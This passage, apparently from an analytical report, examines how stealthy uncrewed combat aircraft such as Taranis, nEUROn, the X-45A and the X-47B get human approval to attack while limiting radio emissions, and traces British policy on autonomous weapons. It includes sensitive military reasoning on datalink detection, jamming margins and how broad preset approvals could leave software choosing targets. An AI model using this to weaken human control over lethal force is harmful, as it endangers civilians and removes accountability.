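Wiggall also said that a manoeuvre could "blank" Taranis's line-of-sight link to its ground station by putting the aircraft's own body between the antenna and the station. Suppose the aircraft has its antenna in its belly and is flying at an altitude of 10 kilometres, with the station 100 kilometres off to one side. The station then lies about six degrees below the horizontal. If the aircraft banks more than six degrees towards the station, the wing on that side drops below the line of sight and the belly antenna points away. Ordinary turns are much steeper. Antennas on both the top and the belly would reduce the problem, but BAE has not published where it put them.

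Planners can prevent blanking in automatic mode because they know every turn in advance. This is harder in autonomous mode, when the software chooses the turns and the aircraft may have to swerve around a missile site. If an aircraft is turning when it sends a request for approval, the request may not arrive. The commander might also be unable to call off an attack he has approved, because the aircraft has banked to carry it out. The engineers discussed blanking as a matter of test planning, and AIN's report does not connect it with approval.

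The Woomera range also helped because, according to AIN, it had little electromagnetic activity that could interfere with the link. Paddy Bourne, the chief engineer, listed "secure communications" among the areas where Taranis had pushed the boundaries of technology. A secure link is usually one that an enemy cannot read, imitate or easily jam. Bourne did not claim that an enemy would fail to detect the link, and BAE has not reported a trial in which anyone tried to detect it.

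### Simulated weapons and an undisclosed third phase

The ministry decided in 2006 that Taranis would not release a real weapon. It planned an "emulated weapon release" as part of a realistic mission, and wanted to investigate separately whether the aircraft could carry ground-attack weapons. In 2014 Garside refused to discuss weapons, and AIN understood that the programme did not plan to drop any.

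A simulated release can test the exchange between aircraft and commander almost as well as a real one, since the image, the decision and the reply are the same. It leaves out the bay doors, the bomb and the physical consequences of a mistake. nEUROn's bomb drop in Sweden included some of these, although nobody reported that the software had found the target. The second phase of Taranis flights came closer to a complete attack, running from search through approval to a simulated strike.

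The ministry has kept much else secret. AIN's *UK Finally Reveals Flight Trials of Taranis UCAS* (2014) reports that the longest early flight lasted about an hour. Garside would not give the number of flights or the hours flown, and in 2014 the ministry still barred BAE from naming Woomera.

Almost nothing is public about the third phase. AIN reported in 2016, from a talk by BAE's engineers, that the phase had ended successfully in August 2015 and that the engineers did not have the ministry's permission to discuss it. But in 50SkyShades' *Taranis to enter third testing phase* (2015), a FlightGlobal report from that October, Squadron Leader Archie Brown of the ministry described the phase as still to come, towards the end of the year. AIN's date is probably more reliable because its report came later and relied on BAE's engineers, although neither outlet explained the discrepancy.

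By the third phase the aircraft had already flown with all its stealth features, so this was the natural time to test requests for approval under limited emissions, if the ministry wanted to. Without a public account, nobody outside the programme can say whether it did.

### BAE's silent-mode scenario for a future aircraft

BAE addressed the conflict between radio silence and target approval more directly at the Farnborough air show in July 2016. It presented a scenario about a possible future aircraft rather than a Taranis flight. Britain and France were then paying for a joint study of such an aircraft. Visitors watched three screens showing the tactical situation, a map and the state of the aircraft, including its fuel and weapons. Drew Steele, who worked on requirements for BAE's future aircraft, told reporters that the company wanted to show how crewed and uncrewed aircraft might work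 together.

In the scenario, the uncrewed aircraft takes off and uses its own "sense and avoid" system to keep clear of other traffic. It sends a burst transmission of status data to the ground station and refuels autonomously from a crewed tanker. It then goes into silent mode.

Still silent, it detects surface-to-air missile sites. It compares their positions with information it received over Link 16 from an E-3, a large radar and command aircraft. Then it renews contact with the ground station, where the mission commander reviews the target and gives permission to engage. The strike should clear a way for Typhoon fighters, already in the air with heavier and more varied weapons, to attack other targets in the area.

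The aircraft thus transmits before it enters the dangerous area and again when it needs a decision. Allam had described the same idea, sending data only when necessary, in about 2007. Comparison with the E-3's information also helps the commander, because two independent reports of a missile site in the same place are stronger evidence than a single image, and some of that evidence can reach him without any transmission from the uncrewed aircraft.

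In this scenario, the aircraft also renews contact at the riskiest time to transmit, when it is within detection range of the missile sites it would attack. In AIN's account, BAE did not say how the aircraft would send its request. A 500-bit message giving a site's type and position would take a tenth of a second even at five kilobits per second, but a commander who insisted on seeing the target would need a much faster and more powerful link. The account also leaves out how long the aircraft would wait for an answer and whether it would circle or leave if none came.

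Steele presented the scenario as a basis for discussion. He asked whether the tanker's crew might control the refuelling and whether the commander of the Typhoons might take over the uncrewed aircraft. The commander could then presumably approve the attack from nearby, which would shorten the most important link, the one carrying that approval. AIN thought it would be about another 15 years before anyone flew such a mission.

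### The Drone Wars UK criticism and the government's answer

Drone Wars UK, a small group that opposes armed drones, objected to Taranis as soon as BAE announced its first flights. The group's *BAE Systems joins the drones PR push with media briefing on Taranis* (2014) acknowledged that BAE and the ministry insisted on a person in the loop, but still called the aircraft "undeniably one more step towards autonomous weaponry". Its director, Chris Cole, also raised an objection that would apply even if a person approved every strike. He compared stealthy autonomous drones with the first-strike nuclear weapons of the Cold War and argued that they made the world more dangerous because states could use them to launch attacks wherever they saw a threat.

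In 2018, Burt argued that drones could become autonomous weapons gradually, because developers can "bolt on" one new feature after another. He used a definition from the International Committee of the Red Cross, which counts a weapon as autonomous if it can select and attack targets without human intervention. An aircraft that already flies, searches and recognises targets by itself needs only the removal of the approval step to meet that definition.

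Clive Marrison, BAE's Taranis programme manager, told the Daily Express in June 2016 that the rules of engagement would very probably continue to require a human decision on targets, but that they "could change". Drone Wars UK's *BAE Systems pushing ahead with autonomous drone targeting* cited a Times report that BAE was working on the assumption that Britain might one day need an autonomous strike capability. After speaking to a member of the development team, Wathall wrote in the Forces News article *The RAF Drones That Could Kill Without Human Approval* that the aircraft's checkpoints required a human go-ahead, but that they could be removed.

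Wathall also wrote that international law required human intervention. The laws of war restrict whom and what a commander may attack, but no treaty specifically requires a person to approve each strike by an uncrewed aircraft. That requirement came from British policy, so a British government could relax it.

Given these remarks, the software could probably have continued without approval if someone had changed its settings, which fits the variable autonomy Allam had described. The remarks are not evidence that Taranis could have chosen targets reliably by itself. Burt wrote only that it "appears to have the capacity" to identify and attack targets autonomously, and neither he nor BAE gave figures on how often it chose correctly.

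The government replied to that week's newspaper reports on 10 June 2016 in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Defence in the Media* (2016). A spokesperson said that Britain had no fully autonomous weapon systems and "no intention of developing or acquiring them", and that its weapons would always be under human control as "an absolute guarantee" of human oversight, authority and accountability.

The reply is a clear commitment on policy, although the ministry defined "fully autonomous" more narrowly than Burt did. The newspapers had already reported that British rules required human approval. Their story was that BAE might build in the capability in case those rules changed, and the spokesperson neither confirmed nor denied this. The government issues the rules of engagement to its forces and can revise them without a vote in Parliament. If Marrison's team had prepared the software, the government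 could also do so without rebuilding the aircraft.

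## How the four designs fit human approval with limited emissions

The X-45A, nEUROn and Taranis programmes each left the decision to attack to a person on the ground, while the X-47B programme never got as far as an attack. Whether that decision can reach an aircraft that is avoiding detection depends on how much the aircraft has to transmit and what it does if it receives no reply. The developers published only some of these details.

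### The four aircraft compared

| | X-45A | X-47B | nEUROn | Taranis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sent to the operator | Radar image (probably simulated), status, proposed route and attack | Altitude, fuel, status and faults | Image of the recognised target, reconnaissance images, status | Image of the matched target, flight and engine data |
| Link | Direct radio; satellite for about six minutes in one flight | Three radio control links | Ku band and V/UHF | Direct radio; band and capacity not disclosed |
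| Who approved an attack | Pilot-operator on the ground | Nobody, as there was no attack | Ground-station operator by design; for the 2015 bomb, not disclosed | Mission commander |
| Weapon | Two real, inert bombs in 2004; simulated in 2005 | None | One real bomb, usually described as inert | Simulated |
| Truly low observable? | No: stealthy shape, metal structure, no treatment | Only in part: "low-observable relevant" | Yes, by the partners' account; measurements not disclosed | Yes from the second phase, by BAE's account; measurements not disclosed |
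| Lost link | Loiter, continue or return; effect on an attack not disclosed | Return to base, or fly past the ship and try again | Aircraft handles it on board; effect on an attack not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Approval under emission limits or jamming | One image sent within time and bandwidth limits; otherwise not disclosed | Not applicable | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

The table includes the X-45A's satellite link, but Boeing (2004) mentioned only altitude and airspeed commands on it, not target images or attack approval. The longer-range X-45C would have needed a satellite or a relay aircraft to carry both.

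The X-47B's links are surprisingly well documented for an aircraft without weapons. In Unmanned Systems Technology's *Rockwell Collins’ Tactical Targeting Network Technology Instrumental in X-47B Unmanned Demonstrator Trials* (2013), the supplier described its network, TTNT, as part of the aircraft's command and control and as a long-range link with a high data rate. AINonline (2009) reported a plan for the landing signal officer to use TTNT to signal his decision when the aircraft was three-quarters of a mile, or about 20 seconds, from touchdown. This was the closest the X-47B came to a release authorization, since a person had to give a quick answer at a set point. But the ship and the aircraft were already in constant contact, so the exchange did not make the aircraft any easier to find.

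Captain Jaime Engdahl, the programme manager, told LexLeader that if all three links failed, the X-47B would try to return to Patuxent River, its base in Maryland. He added that his team would not deliberately cut the links in flight. This was a reasonable precaution near a populated shore, but it meant those flights did not deliberately test this response.

Links also failed without anyone interfering. According to USNI News' *Navy Restarts X-47B Carrier Testing* (2013), a communications malfunction on the deck of USS Theodore Roosevelt stopped the controllers from advancing the X-47B's throttle past idle. The aircraft took off about two hours later.

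### Three ways to combine approval with silence

A stealthy aircraft can get permission to attack, or do without it, in three ways:

- **Brief contact.** The aircraft stays silent until it has found a target, sends a picture or description, and waits for the answer.
- **Prior approval.** A person authorizes the attack before the aircraft goes silent, and the aircraft carries it out without further contact.
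- **Decision by the aircraft.** Software selects the target and releases the weapon, and no person has approved that particular target.

BAE described brief contact with the operator most fully, in its 2016 scenario for a future aircraft. nEUROn's design is compatible with brief contact. Dassault Aviation and its partners wrote that the operator would receive the image of a recognised target over a "real-time" datalink, which could open briefly or stay open throughout the flight. In Leonardo's description, the aircraft recognises the target "in stealth mode" and then requests approval, a sequence that suits brief contact. The X-45A's planned attack also involved sending an image and receiving an answer, but DARPA did not describe the aircraft as silent before or after this exchange.

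The operator's position affects how much power the aircraft needs for brief contact. Lewis reported that the X-45's control station might sit in a command headquarters, on a ship, or on a large radar aircraft such as the AWACS. At 150 kilometres from the operator, the uncrewed aircraft would need only a ninth of the power it would need at 450 kilometres to send the same picture at the same speed. The programme left the choice of location until after the demonstration.

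Of the four designs, the X-45A came closest to prior approval. In April 2004 its operator cleared the release before the aircraft calculated that it was in range. Boeing described the radars in the final mission of August 2005 as "pre-identified", so the pilot could in principle have authorized an attack on them before the aircraft entered the defended area. He approved only the route beforehand and authorized the attack later, which let him decide closer to the time of the attack but required communication at the most dangerous stage.

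nEUROn could receive a new target from military command networks through its ground station. If the firing authorization could arrive in the same message, the aircraft could attack without transmitting at all. The partners listed target validation and firing authorization as operator decisions but did not say when the operator had to make them. BAE left the same question open for Taranis. Planners could approve a fixed target such as an aircraft shelter before take-off, yet in the published trials the commander approved every target from an image sent during the flight.

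An aircraft with prior approval can receive messages without transmitting, so the operator can send a cancellation if he learns that civilians have moved close to the target. He will not know whether it arrived unless the aircraft transmits a reply, which makes the cancellation a weaker safeguard than a decision made at the last moment.

None of the programmes had a stated plan to let the aircraft decide on weapon release, but people in two of them treated it as a later possibility. The X-45 office expected the aircraft to earn more independence as confidence grew, and the manager of Taranis said that the rules requiring a human decision could change. DARPA's 1998 idea of "prior consent" to attacks on pop-up threats would also, in practice, have left some of the decision to the aircraft, since it covered sites that nobody had yet seen. The nEUROn partners left less room for this because they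 listed firing authorization as "always under operators control", though they were describing a demonstrator.

The Navy did not choose among the three options for the armed aircraft that was supposed to follow the X-47B. Its officers promised that a person would direct every weapon release. That rules out decision by the aircraft but allows either brief contact or prior approval.

### What "continue the mission" can mean

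Dave Lanham of the Air Force Research Laboratory told Lewis that an aircraft that loses its link could loiter, continue the mission or return to base. Continuing could mean acting on prior approval or letting the aircraft decide, depending on whether a person had already chosen the target.

A mission plan could use the same phrase for two different responses to a lost link. If the link fails after an operator has confirmed a missile battery at known coordinates and authorised the attack, an aircraft that continues is carrying out a person's decision. If the link fails while the aircraft is still searching, and it attacks whatever its software recognises, the software has chosen the target.

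The difference is harder to see when the target moves. Suppose the operator approves a launcher beside a road, and it drives two kilometres away before the aircraft arrives. Software that searches the area and attacks the best match is making a new choice, even though a person approved "the launcher". If the approval covers only the original coordinates, the aircraft has to end the attack. If it covers a type of vehicle, the aircraft can continue and may attack a similar vehicle that nobody has examined.

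The age of an approval also matters, because one given five minutes ago probably still fits the situation, while one given three hours ago may not. A designer could make each approval expire after a set time, so an aircraft that had lost contact would eventually have to abandon the attack. The public descriptions of the four aircraft do not mention such a limit.

### How long a request takes

The numbers in this example are illustrative and are not taken from any of the four aircraft. The aircraft sends an image of 2 megabits, about the size of an uncompressed black-and-white picture of 512 by 512 pixels. The operator takes 30 seconds to decide and sends a reply of one kilobit. The aircraft flies at 200 metres per second.

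| Step | Link at 100 kilobits per second | Link at 10 megabits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft sends the image | 20 s | 0.2 s |
| Operator decides | 30 s | 30 s |
| Ground station sends the reply | 0.01 s | 0.0001 s |
| Whole exchange | About 50 s | About 30 s |
| Distance flown meanwhile | 10 km | 6 km |
| Time the aircraft spends transmitting | 20 s | 0.2 s |

A geostationary satellite would add about half a second to the exchange between aircraft and operator, because the signal has to travel up and down twice.

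The faster link shortens the whole exchange by only 40 per cent, because the operator's decision takes up most of the remaining time, but it cuts transmission time by 99 per cent. The aircraft can stay silent while the operator decides and listen for the reply. Giving the operator a full minute would therefore not make the aircraft transmit for longer, although it would fly another six kilometres.

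Engineers can also shorten the transmission, which helps protect the aircraft, by sending only part of the image. A crop of 128 by 128 pixels around the target contains a sixteenth of the data and takes 1.3 seconds on the slow link. If each pixel covers 30 centimetres of ground, the full image shows an area 154 metres across and the crop shows one 38 metres across. The operator could still recognise a launcher ten metres long in the crop, but he might not see a house 50 metres away, which he would need to know about to judge the attack.

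The example assumes that one image is enough. If the operator asks for a second view, the aircraft transmits for twice as long, and on the slow link the exchange takes about 70 seconds even if he needs no more time to decide. If the aircraft also confirms receipt of his answer, it transmits for another hundredth of a second.

### Radar tracking and passive detection

An enemy can find the aircraft by its radar echo or its radio signal, and keeping exposure brief gives more protection against radar. A surveillance radar that turns once every ten seconds would receive at most one echo from an aircraft that shows an unfavourable side for five seconds. Radar crews usually need several echoes in a row before they have a track, which is an estimate of the aircraft's path. To shoot, they must then follow the aircraft until the missile arrives. A missile that averages one kilometre per second takes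 50 seconds to cover 50 kilometres.

If a radio receiver covers the right frequency and direction, its operators need only a single burst of 0.2 seconds to detect an aircraft and determine its rough direction. With two receivers some distance apart, they can cross the bearings to estimate its position. An error of one degree shifts a bearing by about 1.7 kilometres at a distance of 100 kilometres.

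That estimate goes out of date quickly, because a minute after the burst an aircraft flying at 200 metres per second could be anywhere within 12 kilometres, an area of about 450 square kilometres. A missile crew can therefore use the burst to decide where to search, but not to aim. By the fourth-root rule, a radar that puts 16 times as much energy into that part of the sky doubles its detection range there. Passive detection can thus allow a radar to track an aircraft it would otherwise have missed.

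A short burst is also easier to miss. A receiver that sweeps all its frequencies every two seconds passes over a 20-second transmission about ten times, but has only about a one-in-ten chance of catching a 0.2-second one. A more advanced receiver that watches all the frequencies at once does not have this problem.

Sending data 100 times faster in a burst takes 100 times the power, so a receiver that reacts to signal strength could notice it from ten times further away, as far as the horizon allows. A narrow beam can make up for this, but the developers of nEUROn and Taranis have not published their beam widths.

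### Did any trial test approval under emission limits or jamming?

The closest published case to human approval with limited emissions is the radar image that the X-45A sent under time and bandwidth limits on 20 March 2004. Such limits force engineers to keep the message short, as emissions control would. But Davis did not mention anyone listening for the signal, and the team had flown the same mission plan as a dry run three days earlier, which an Air Force officer said had helped to configure the communications software.

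The Taranis team worked in easier conditions, over the Woomera range, which AIN described as electromagnetically quiet. Those conditions suit a prototype's first flights, but an armed successor would face the opposite near a defended target.

Dassault Aviation tested nEUROn's datalink and its visibility to radar in separate phases, and did not report a flight in which anyone tried to jam or detect the link. The partners' slides do include a design requirement for the ground station to work in a "demanding EM [electromagnetic] environment".

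A trial may have taken place without being published. A government would have good reason to keep the results secret, since knowing the distance at which a receiver can detect a datalink would help an enemy. nEUROn's later flights with the French forces or the undisclosed third phase of Taranis flights could have included such a test.

The developers said that the aircraft were hard to detect on radar and that a person approved attacks, and they had evidence for both claims. That evidence does not show that an aircraft can stay hard to detect while a person approves an attack, though the claims may have left that impression. Radar measurements do not cover the datalink, and a successful approval over a quiet test range does not show how the link would fare against an enemy.

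### The case for the developers' position

Approval requires little data. In the example above, the aircraft transmits for a fifth of a second, or 20 seconds on the slow link. The enemy will learn about the attack anyway when the bomb lands, so a burst one minute before release endangers the aircraft much less than the same burst an hour earlier, when it still has to cross the defended area.

Many targets do not need even that. Unlike a mobile launcher, a runway or hardened command post stays in place, so a person can study good images of it for hours and approve the attack before take-off. This is likely to be a better decision than one an operator makes in 30 seconds from a small infrared picture.

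Other aircraft and satellites can supply some of the evidence the operator needs. Lewis reported plans to equip the X-45 with a system in which receivers on several aircraft share their measurements to locate an enemy radar. Lanham wanted the aircraft itself to carry as few sensors as possible, although his reasons were cost and weight. When the evidence comes from elsewhere, the operator can decide without a picture from the uncrewed aircraft.

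A yes-or-no answer is also hard to jam. Suppose the ground station is 300 kilometres from the aircraft and an equally powerful jammer near the target is 30 kilometres from the aircraft. The jammer's signal reaches the aircraft 100 times stronger than the station's. But the station can spread a 100-bit answer over one second and ten megahertz of radio spectrum, and a receiver set to the same spreading pattern improves the answer's strength relative to the jamming by a factor of about 100,000. The jammer would need roughly 1,000 times the station's power to block the answer. These figures are also illustrative and assume both sides use similar antennas.

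A design that requires consent also fails safely for the people on the ground, because the aircraft does not attack if it receives no answer. The air force loses an opportunity, but it can send the aircraft again and no pilot is at risk.

Demonstrators also normally test technologies separately. The X-45A tested the division of work between operator and software, and its builders never claimed that it was fully stealthy. Trying to prove everything in the first aircraft would probably have cost more and made each failure less informative.

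### The case against it

All these arguments are weaker against a mobile missile launcher that switches on its radar during the mission. Nobody can approve such a target before take-off, and other sensors may not have seen it. The aircraft then has to request approval when it is already close to the launcher, and the launcher's crew may drive away before the answer comes.

An enemy who knows that the aircraft needs human approval has a reason to attack the link to its operator. Defense Industry Daily's *Ride on the Ray* describes jamming around the X-45A's most demanding targets as nearly certain, argues that this raises the need for autonomy, and notes that the range of such an aircraft almost guarantees a satellite relay. The argument for autonomy is strong for flying and navigation, where software can replace the operator without anyone being killed by mistake. It is not a reason to let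 software choose the target, because jamming the link does not make the software any better at recognising one.

A jammer can reach 1,000 times the station's power with a much smaller transmitter if it concentrates its signal towards the aircraft. Against a station that transmits 100 watts in all directions, it needs the equivalent of 100 kilowatts, which a one-kilowatt transmitter can achieve by concentrating its signal 100-fold. The station can concentrate its signal too, if it knows where the aircraft is. But a silent aircraft does not report its position, so the operator may have to rely on the flight plan, which the software may have changed to avoid a threat.

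Having the aircraft return home with its bombs when its link is jammed is safe, but that rule may also be hard to keep in a war. If jamming regularly prevents attacks, a commander has a motive to replace individual approvals with broad ones, such as permission to attack any radar of a given type in a given area. A spokesperson could still say that a person had authorized every attack, but the operator would have seen none of the targets and the aircraft would in effect be selecting them.

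The developers' remarks suggest that this work was unfinished. After the first X-47B landings, Rear Admiral Mat Winter told USNI News that the Navy's technical concerns for the armed successor were about the control systems, including the network and the algorithms, rather than the aircraft. In 2016 Paddy Bourne, the chief engineer of Taranis, said that the British-French study of a future aircraft would cover communications and ground control, and he called having a person in the loop "an important aspect" of it, according to AIN.

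On the public evidence, the developers' position is convincing for fixed sites and plausible for a stationary launcher found when nobody is jamming. It is unproven for a mobile radar with a jammer nearby, the kind of target that GAO and the X-45 officials had worried about from the start. If an aircraft needed consent to attack that radar and no reply arrived, it would have to leave the radar alone, and the crewed aircraft behind it would have to fly past a working missile site or turn back.

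## British policy after Taranis

In 2010 the Ministry of Defence promised that if aircraft like Taranis entered service, military crews on the ground would control them "at all times". Ministers and officials have since described human control of weapons in several other ways, which are more detailed but give the armed forces more freedom to release a weapon from an aircraft that is out of contact.

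### Ministers' answers in 2013 and 2014

Lord Astor of Hever, a defence minister, told the House of Lords on 26 March 2013 that weapons would "always—always—be under human control". In the same exchange, recorded in Hansard's *Armed Forces* (2013), he said that a few naval defences could operate automatically once naval personnel had set the parameters, so he did not mean that a person would approve every shot. He compared these defences to an automatic gearbox, which changes gear at a given speed in the same way each time. A fully autonomous weapon, in his account, would rely on artificial intelligence for high-level decisions, and nobody could predict the result in detail.

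Alistair Burt, a Foreign Office minister, explained this idea of control to the Commons that June. In Hansard's *Lethal Autonomous Robotics* (2013), the MP Paul Flynn asked how a fully autonomous weapon would differ from a naval weapon that already worked without human intervention once someone had set it. Burt replied that setting the parameters "is the human element", although nobody had to press a button for each missile a ship fired in its own defence.

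He was stricter about attack, saying that no planned offensive system would have the capability to engage targets "without involving a human in the decision-making process". This promise covered what a weapon could do as well as how the armed forces used it. Taranis was then two months from its first flight. BAE's programme manager and others later implied that its software could have attacked without approval after a change of settings. If so, an armed version would have been hard to reconcile with the minister's promise. He also refused a formal moratorium and reserved the right to use new technology as it evolved, within international law.

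Astor gave the most specific commitment in November 2014. According to *UK "mindful of and working to define" meaningful human control* by Article 36, a British group that campaigns on weapons law, he wrote that a person assessed every target in British operations and that "every release of weapons is authorised by a human". In a very small number of cases a person did not acquire the target, but a person still had to authorize the release. This matches the mission commander's role in the Taranis trials. But Astor was describing current practice, and he did not say how long before the release the authorization could come. In the same answer, which also appears in Parallel Parliament's *Autonomous Weapons* (2014), he called "meaningful human control" an emergent concept. The phrase later became central to British policy.

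### The 2017 definition

Ministers also repeated that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and no intention of developing them. The value of that assurance depends on what "fully autonomous" means. The ministry's 2017 doctrine on uncrewed aircraft defined such weapons as machines "with the ability to understand higher-level intent" that could decide on a course of action without depending on human oversight and control. Watts, a researcher at Royal Holloway, University of London, quoted this definition in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, a 2023 submission to a Lords committee. Watts endorsed the criticisms that the definition set a very high and possibly unattainable technical bar and that it differed from those many other states used.

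If BAE had armed Taranis and removed the approval step, the aircraft would have met the International Committee of the Red Cross's definition of an autonomous weapon. Under the 2017 definition, however, the ministry could have said that it was not fully autonomous, because matching an image against preset criteria does not require understanding a commander's intent. Britain could then have fielded the aircraft and still claimed to have no fully autonomous weapons.

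In the June 2013 debate, the Foreign Office minister had accepted a much simpler and less demanding definition than the ministry's. It covered weapons that can select and engage targets without further human intervention once someone has activated them.

In April 2018 a House of Lords committee on artificial intelligence recommended that Britain align its definition of autonomous weapons with the rest of the world's. Army Technology quoted the committee's warning that the country could find itself "stumbling through a semantic haze into dangerous territory". The campaign group Article 36 argued in *Lords AI committee* that Britain might adopt weapons without acceptable human control over the choice of targets because those weapons fell outside its definition. Peter Burt reported later that year that critics had accused the ministry of "a sleight of hand".

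In a written reply on Parallel Parliament, the government said that states had not yet agreed on a definition in the United Nations talks. That is a reason not to adopt someone else's definition, but it does not explain why the British one differed so much from the others.

The ministry has since withdrawn the 2017 text and replaced it with its general doctrine on air power. Watts quoted the November 2022 edition, which states that Britain "does not possess armed autonomous aircraft systems" and does not intend to develop them. He asked the ministry to clarify the statement because the armed forces had ordered the Switchblade 300, a small aircraft that carries a warhead and searches for a target to strike. Its manufacturer says an operator must approve each strike and can call it off. Company officials have also claimed that the technology for a fully autonomous mission "pretty much exists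 today".

### "Context-appropriate human involvement"

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (June 2022) requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in any weapon that identifies, selects and attacks targets. This involvement could be real-time human supervision or "control exercised through the setting of a system's operational parameters". The ministry added that always requiring real-time supervision could be "an unnecessary and inappropriate constraint on operational performance", and gave the example of a ship defending itself against hypersonic missiles, which may arrive faster than a person can react.

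Ministers had used the same reasoning about naval defences in 2013, but made a separate, stricter promise about offensive systems. The 2022 policy applies the choice between human supervision and preset parameters to all weapons that select targets. An attack aircraft's reason for doing without supervision would be to avoid detection rather than to react quickly. The ministry did not discuss whether that reason could justify the same exception.

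The Bishop of Oxford, who sits in the House of Lords, asked for an assurance that British weapons would remain under human supervision at the point of any decision to take a life. Church in Parliament's *Bishop of Oxford asks about autonomous weapons* (2022) records the reply. Baroness Goldie, a defence minister, did not give the assurance. She repeated the two forms of involvement and wrote that rigorous control was possible "without always requiring some form of real-time human supervision". This is the clearest sign that the commitment had changed since 2010, when the ministry volunteered a promise of control "at all times".

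The ministry called it "not acceptable" for a weapon to identify, select and attack targets without context-appropriate human involvement. Officials decide case by case what the context requires, so outsiders cannot tell in advance which weapons this limit excludes. In Article 36's *New UK Government position on "autonomous weapons"*, British members of the Stop Killer Robots campaign welcomed the recognition that a limit exists but said the policy lacked detail.

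### The Lords committee and the government's reply

A second Lords committee, on artificial intelligence in weapon systems, reported on 1 December 2023. Its main conclusions included a stronger role for Parliament in decisions on autonomous weapons (UK Parliament, *Government warned to proceed with caution in development and use of AI*, 2023). That would address a weakness in the Taranis assurances, since ministers can revise rules of engagement without a vote.

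The committee also proposed defining a fully autonomous weapon as one that, once switched on, could find, choose and attack targets with lethal force without further action by an operator. The government refused to adopt this definition, arguing in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee* (2024) that campaigners would treat any official definition as the starting point for a ban. Such a ban, it said, could cover systems that never behaved autonomously in practice, merely because of their "underlying system potential".

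The 2013 promise covered the capability of offensive weapons, so it would have ruled out an aircraft whose software could attack alone, even if its settings required human approval first. In 2024 the government opposed any rule based on capability and relied instead on controls over design and use. This makes practical sense, because engineers could alter the software of almost any modern combat aircraft. It also means that outsiders cannot tell from an aircraft's capabilities what British policy allows it to do.

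The government explained "context-appropriate" by saying that a battle at sea or a high-speed air defence system might justify more autonomy than a complex urban environment. It did not say where between these cases an attack on a missile site in open country falls.

It also described human control as a series of layers. Testing and training come before use; targeting procedures, the setting of parameters and monitoring of the weapon's performance come during it; and investigations come afterwards. Of the controls during use, only monitoring would normally need the aircraft to transmit. The list does not require every control for every weapon.

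According to the reply, training must ensure that people maintain "meaningful human control and accountability" of autonomous weapons at all times, and Britain will maintain human political control of its nuclear weapons at all times. For autonomous weapons, "at all times" no longer implies constant contact, because the government accepts that people can exercise meaningful control by setting limits beforehand.

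The committee did not clearly demand a live link either. It wanted human control at every stage, particularly over selecting and attacking targets. But a passage in Drone Wars UK's *Proceed with caution* (2023), apparently quoting the committee, calls for "human control over the deployment of the system". A commander can control the deployment of an aircraft that then flies without a link.

### The rules on dependable AI

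In November 2024 the UK Ministry of Defence turned the policy into instructions for its own staff, published as *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*. The document does not list permitted or forbidden systems. Whether a system complies is "determined by how it does it", not by what it does. The ministry thought it much more likely that engineers could make a given concept acceptable than that they could not.

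Several of the rules would matter for a successor to Taranis:

- Staff must state where human involvement takes place and who is ultimately responsible, for every agreed use of the system. They must look at this again if the use changes.
- If a system has several modes or levels of autonomy, staff must assess its effects on people in all of them. An aircraft with Taranis's "variable autonomy" would need an assessment of its most independent setting, even if nobody planned to use it.
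- Staff must put measures in place to bound the system's behaviour. The limits can concern place, time or function.
- Projects that use AI to deliver "kinetic effects", which include weapon strikes, receive special attention. The cases with the highest ethical risk go to the ministry's second most senior official or, exceptionally, to ministers.
- Staff must take a system out of use if it behaves outside acceptable bounds, until officials have reviewed it.

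These rules make it harder for a programme to drop the approval step unnoticed, but they do not require the step. Staff can depart from some of the rules if they assess and manage the added risk. The ministry described the document as an ideal end state because many of the supporting tools were still in development.

The ministry also brought back part of the withdrawn 2017 language. It describes an autonomous system as one that acts on "high-level goal-setting" by people and can choose a course of action without depending on human oversight, though that oversight may still be present. Acting on a goal is an easier test to meet than understanding intent. Taranis would probably have met it in autonomous mode, when it chose its own route inside a box of airspace. The description applies only within these rules, and the government still has no official definition of an autonomous weapon.

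The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) describes the first efforts to put the approach into practice through governance, risk management, training and clear accountability. The ministry committed to reviewing the 2024 rules at least every two years, so a review is due by November 2026.

### An aircraft that must be silent over its target

Suppose Britain builds a stealthy armed aircraft and sends it to attack a missile battery. Under strict emissions control, the aircraft can receive messages but does not transmit. The table applies each wording to two cases. In the first, a person approved this battery as a target before the aircraft went silent. In the second, the software finds the battery after the aircraft has gone silent. The answers are interpretations of the wordings, because the ministry has not published its own.

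| Wording | Person approved this target beforehand | Software finds the target during the silence |
|---|---|---|
| 2010: ground crews in control "at all times" | Doubtful, as the crew cannot see what the aircraft is doing | No |
| 2013: a human involved in the decision, for offensive systems | Yes | Probably not |
| 2014: a human assesses every target and authorizes every release | Yes | No |
| 2022: context-appropriate human involvement | Yes | Possibly, if officials accept preset limits as enough |
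| 2024: dependable AI rules | Yes, with the controls on record | Possibly, after special referral |

The newer wording therefore does not require a live link at the moment of release. Officials would still have to judge the particular weapon and its use before allowing release without a link, and lawyers would have to review the weapon. The rules of engagement for a given operation may also be stricter than the published policy.

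In the second case, the outcome depends on how narrow the preset limits are. In the earlier illustration, a search zone contains 200 harmless vehicles and the software mislabels 5 per cent of them as launchers. If the zone is ten kilometres square, the aircraft would find ten false targets. If planners shrink it to two kilometres square around the launcher's last known position, and the vehicles are spread evenly, only eight harmless ones remain inside and the expected number of false targets falls to 0.4. But a launcher that starts from the centre at 30 kilometres an hour would leave the small zone in about two minutes, compared with about ten minutes for the large one.

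Limits tight enough to replace a person's judgement work best against fixed targets, which a person could usually have approved before take-off. Planners have to widen the zone to strike a moving launcher, and the parameters then do much less to determine what the aircraft will hit, though a minister could describe both missions as under meaningful human control.

BAE's 2016 scenario, in which the aircraft breaks its silence to ask the mission commander for permission, would satisfy every wording of British policy since 2013. The 2013 and 2014 policies required some human decision about the target before an attack. Since 2022, asking the commander has been one of several ways to comply with the policy.

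### From the Anglo-French study to Typhoon

Britain and France had planned to build aircraft of this kind together. AIN reported in 2016 that they were spending £120 million on a feasibility study for a Future Combat Air System, involving companies including BAE, Dassault Aviation, Rolls-Royce and Thales. The study covered technical and ethical questions, including the human role that the chief engineer of Taranis had stressed. Each government had promised about $1 billion for a further phase, which would begin in 2017 and produce "operationally representative demonstrators" by 2025.

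Britain and France never built the demonstrators they had planned together. France agreed in 2017 to develop its next combat aircraft with Germany, and in 2018 Britain unveiled its own fighter project, Tempest, which later became a joint programme with Italy and Japan.

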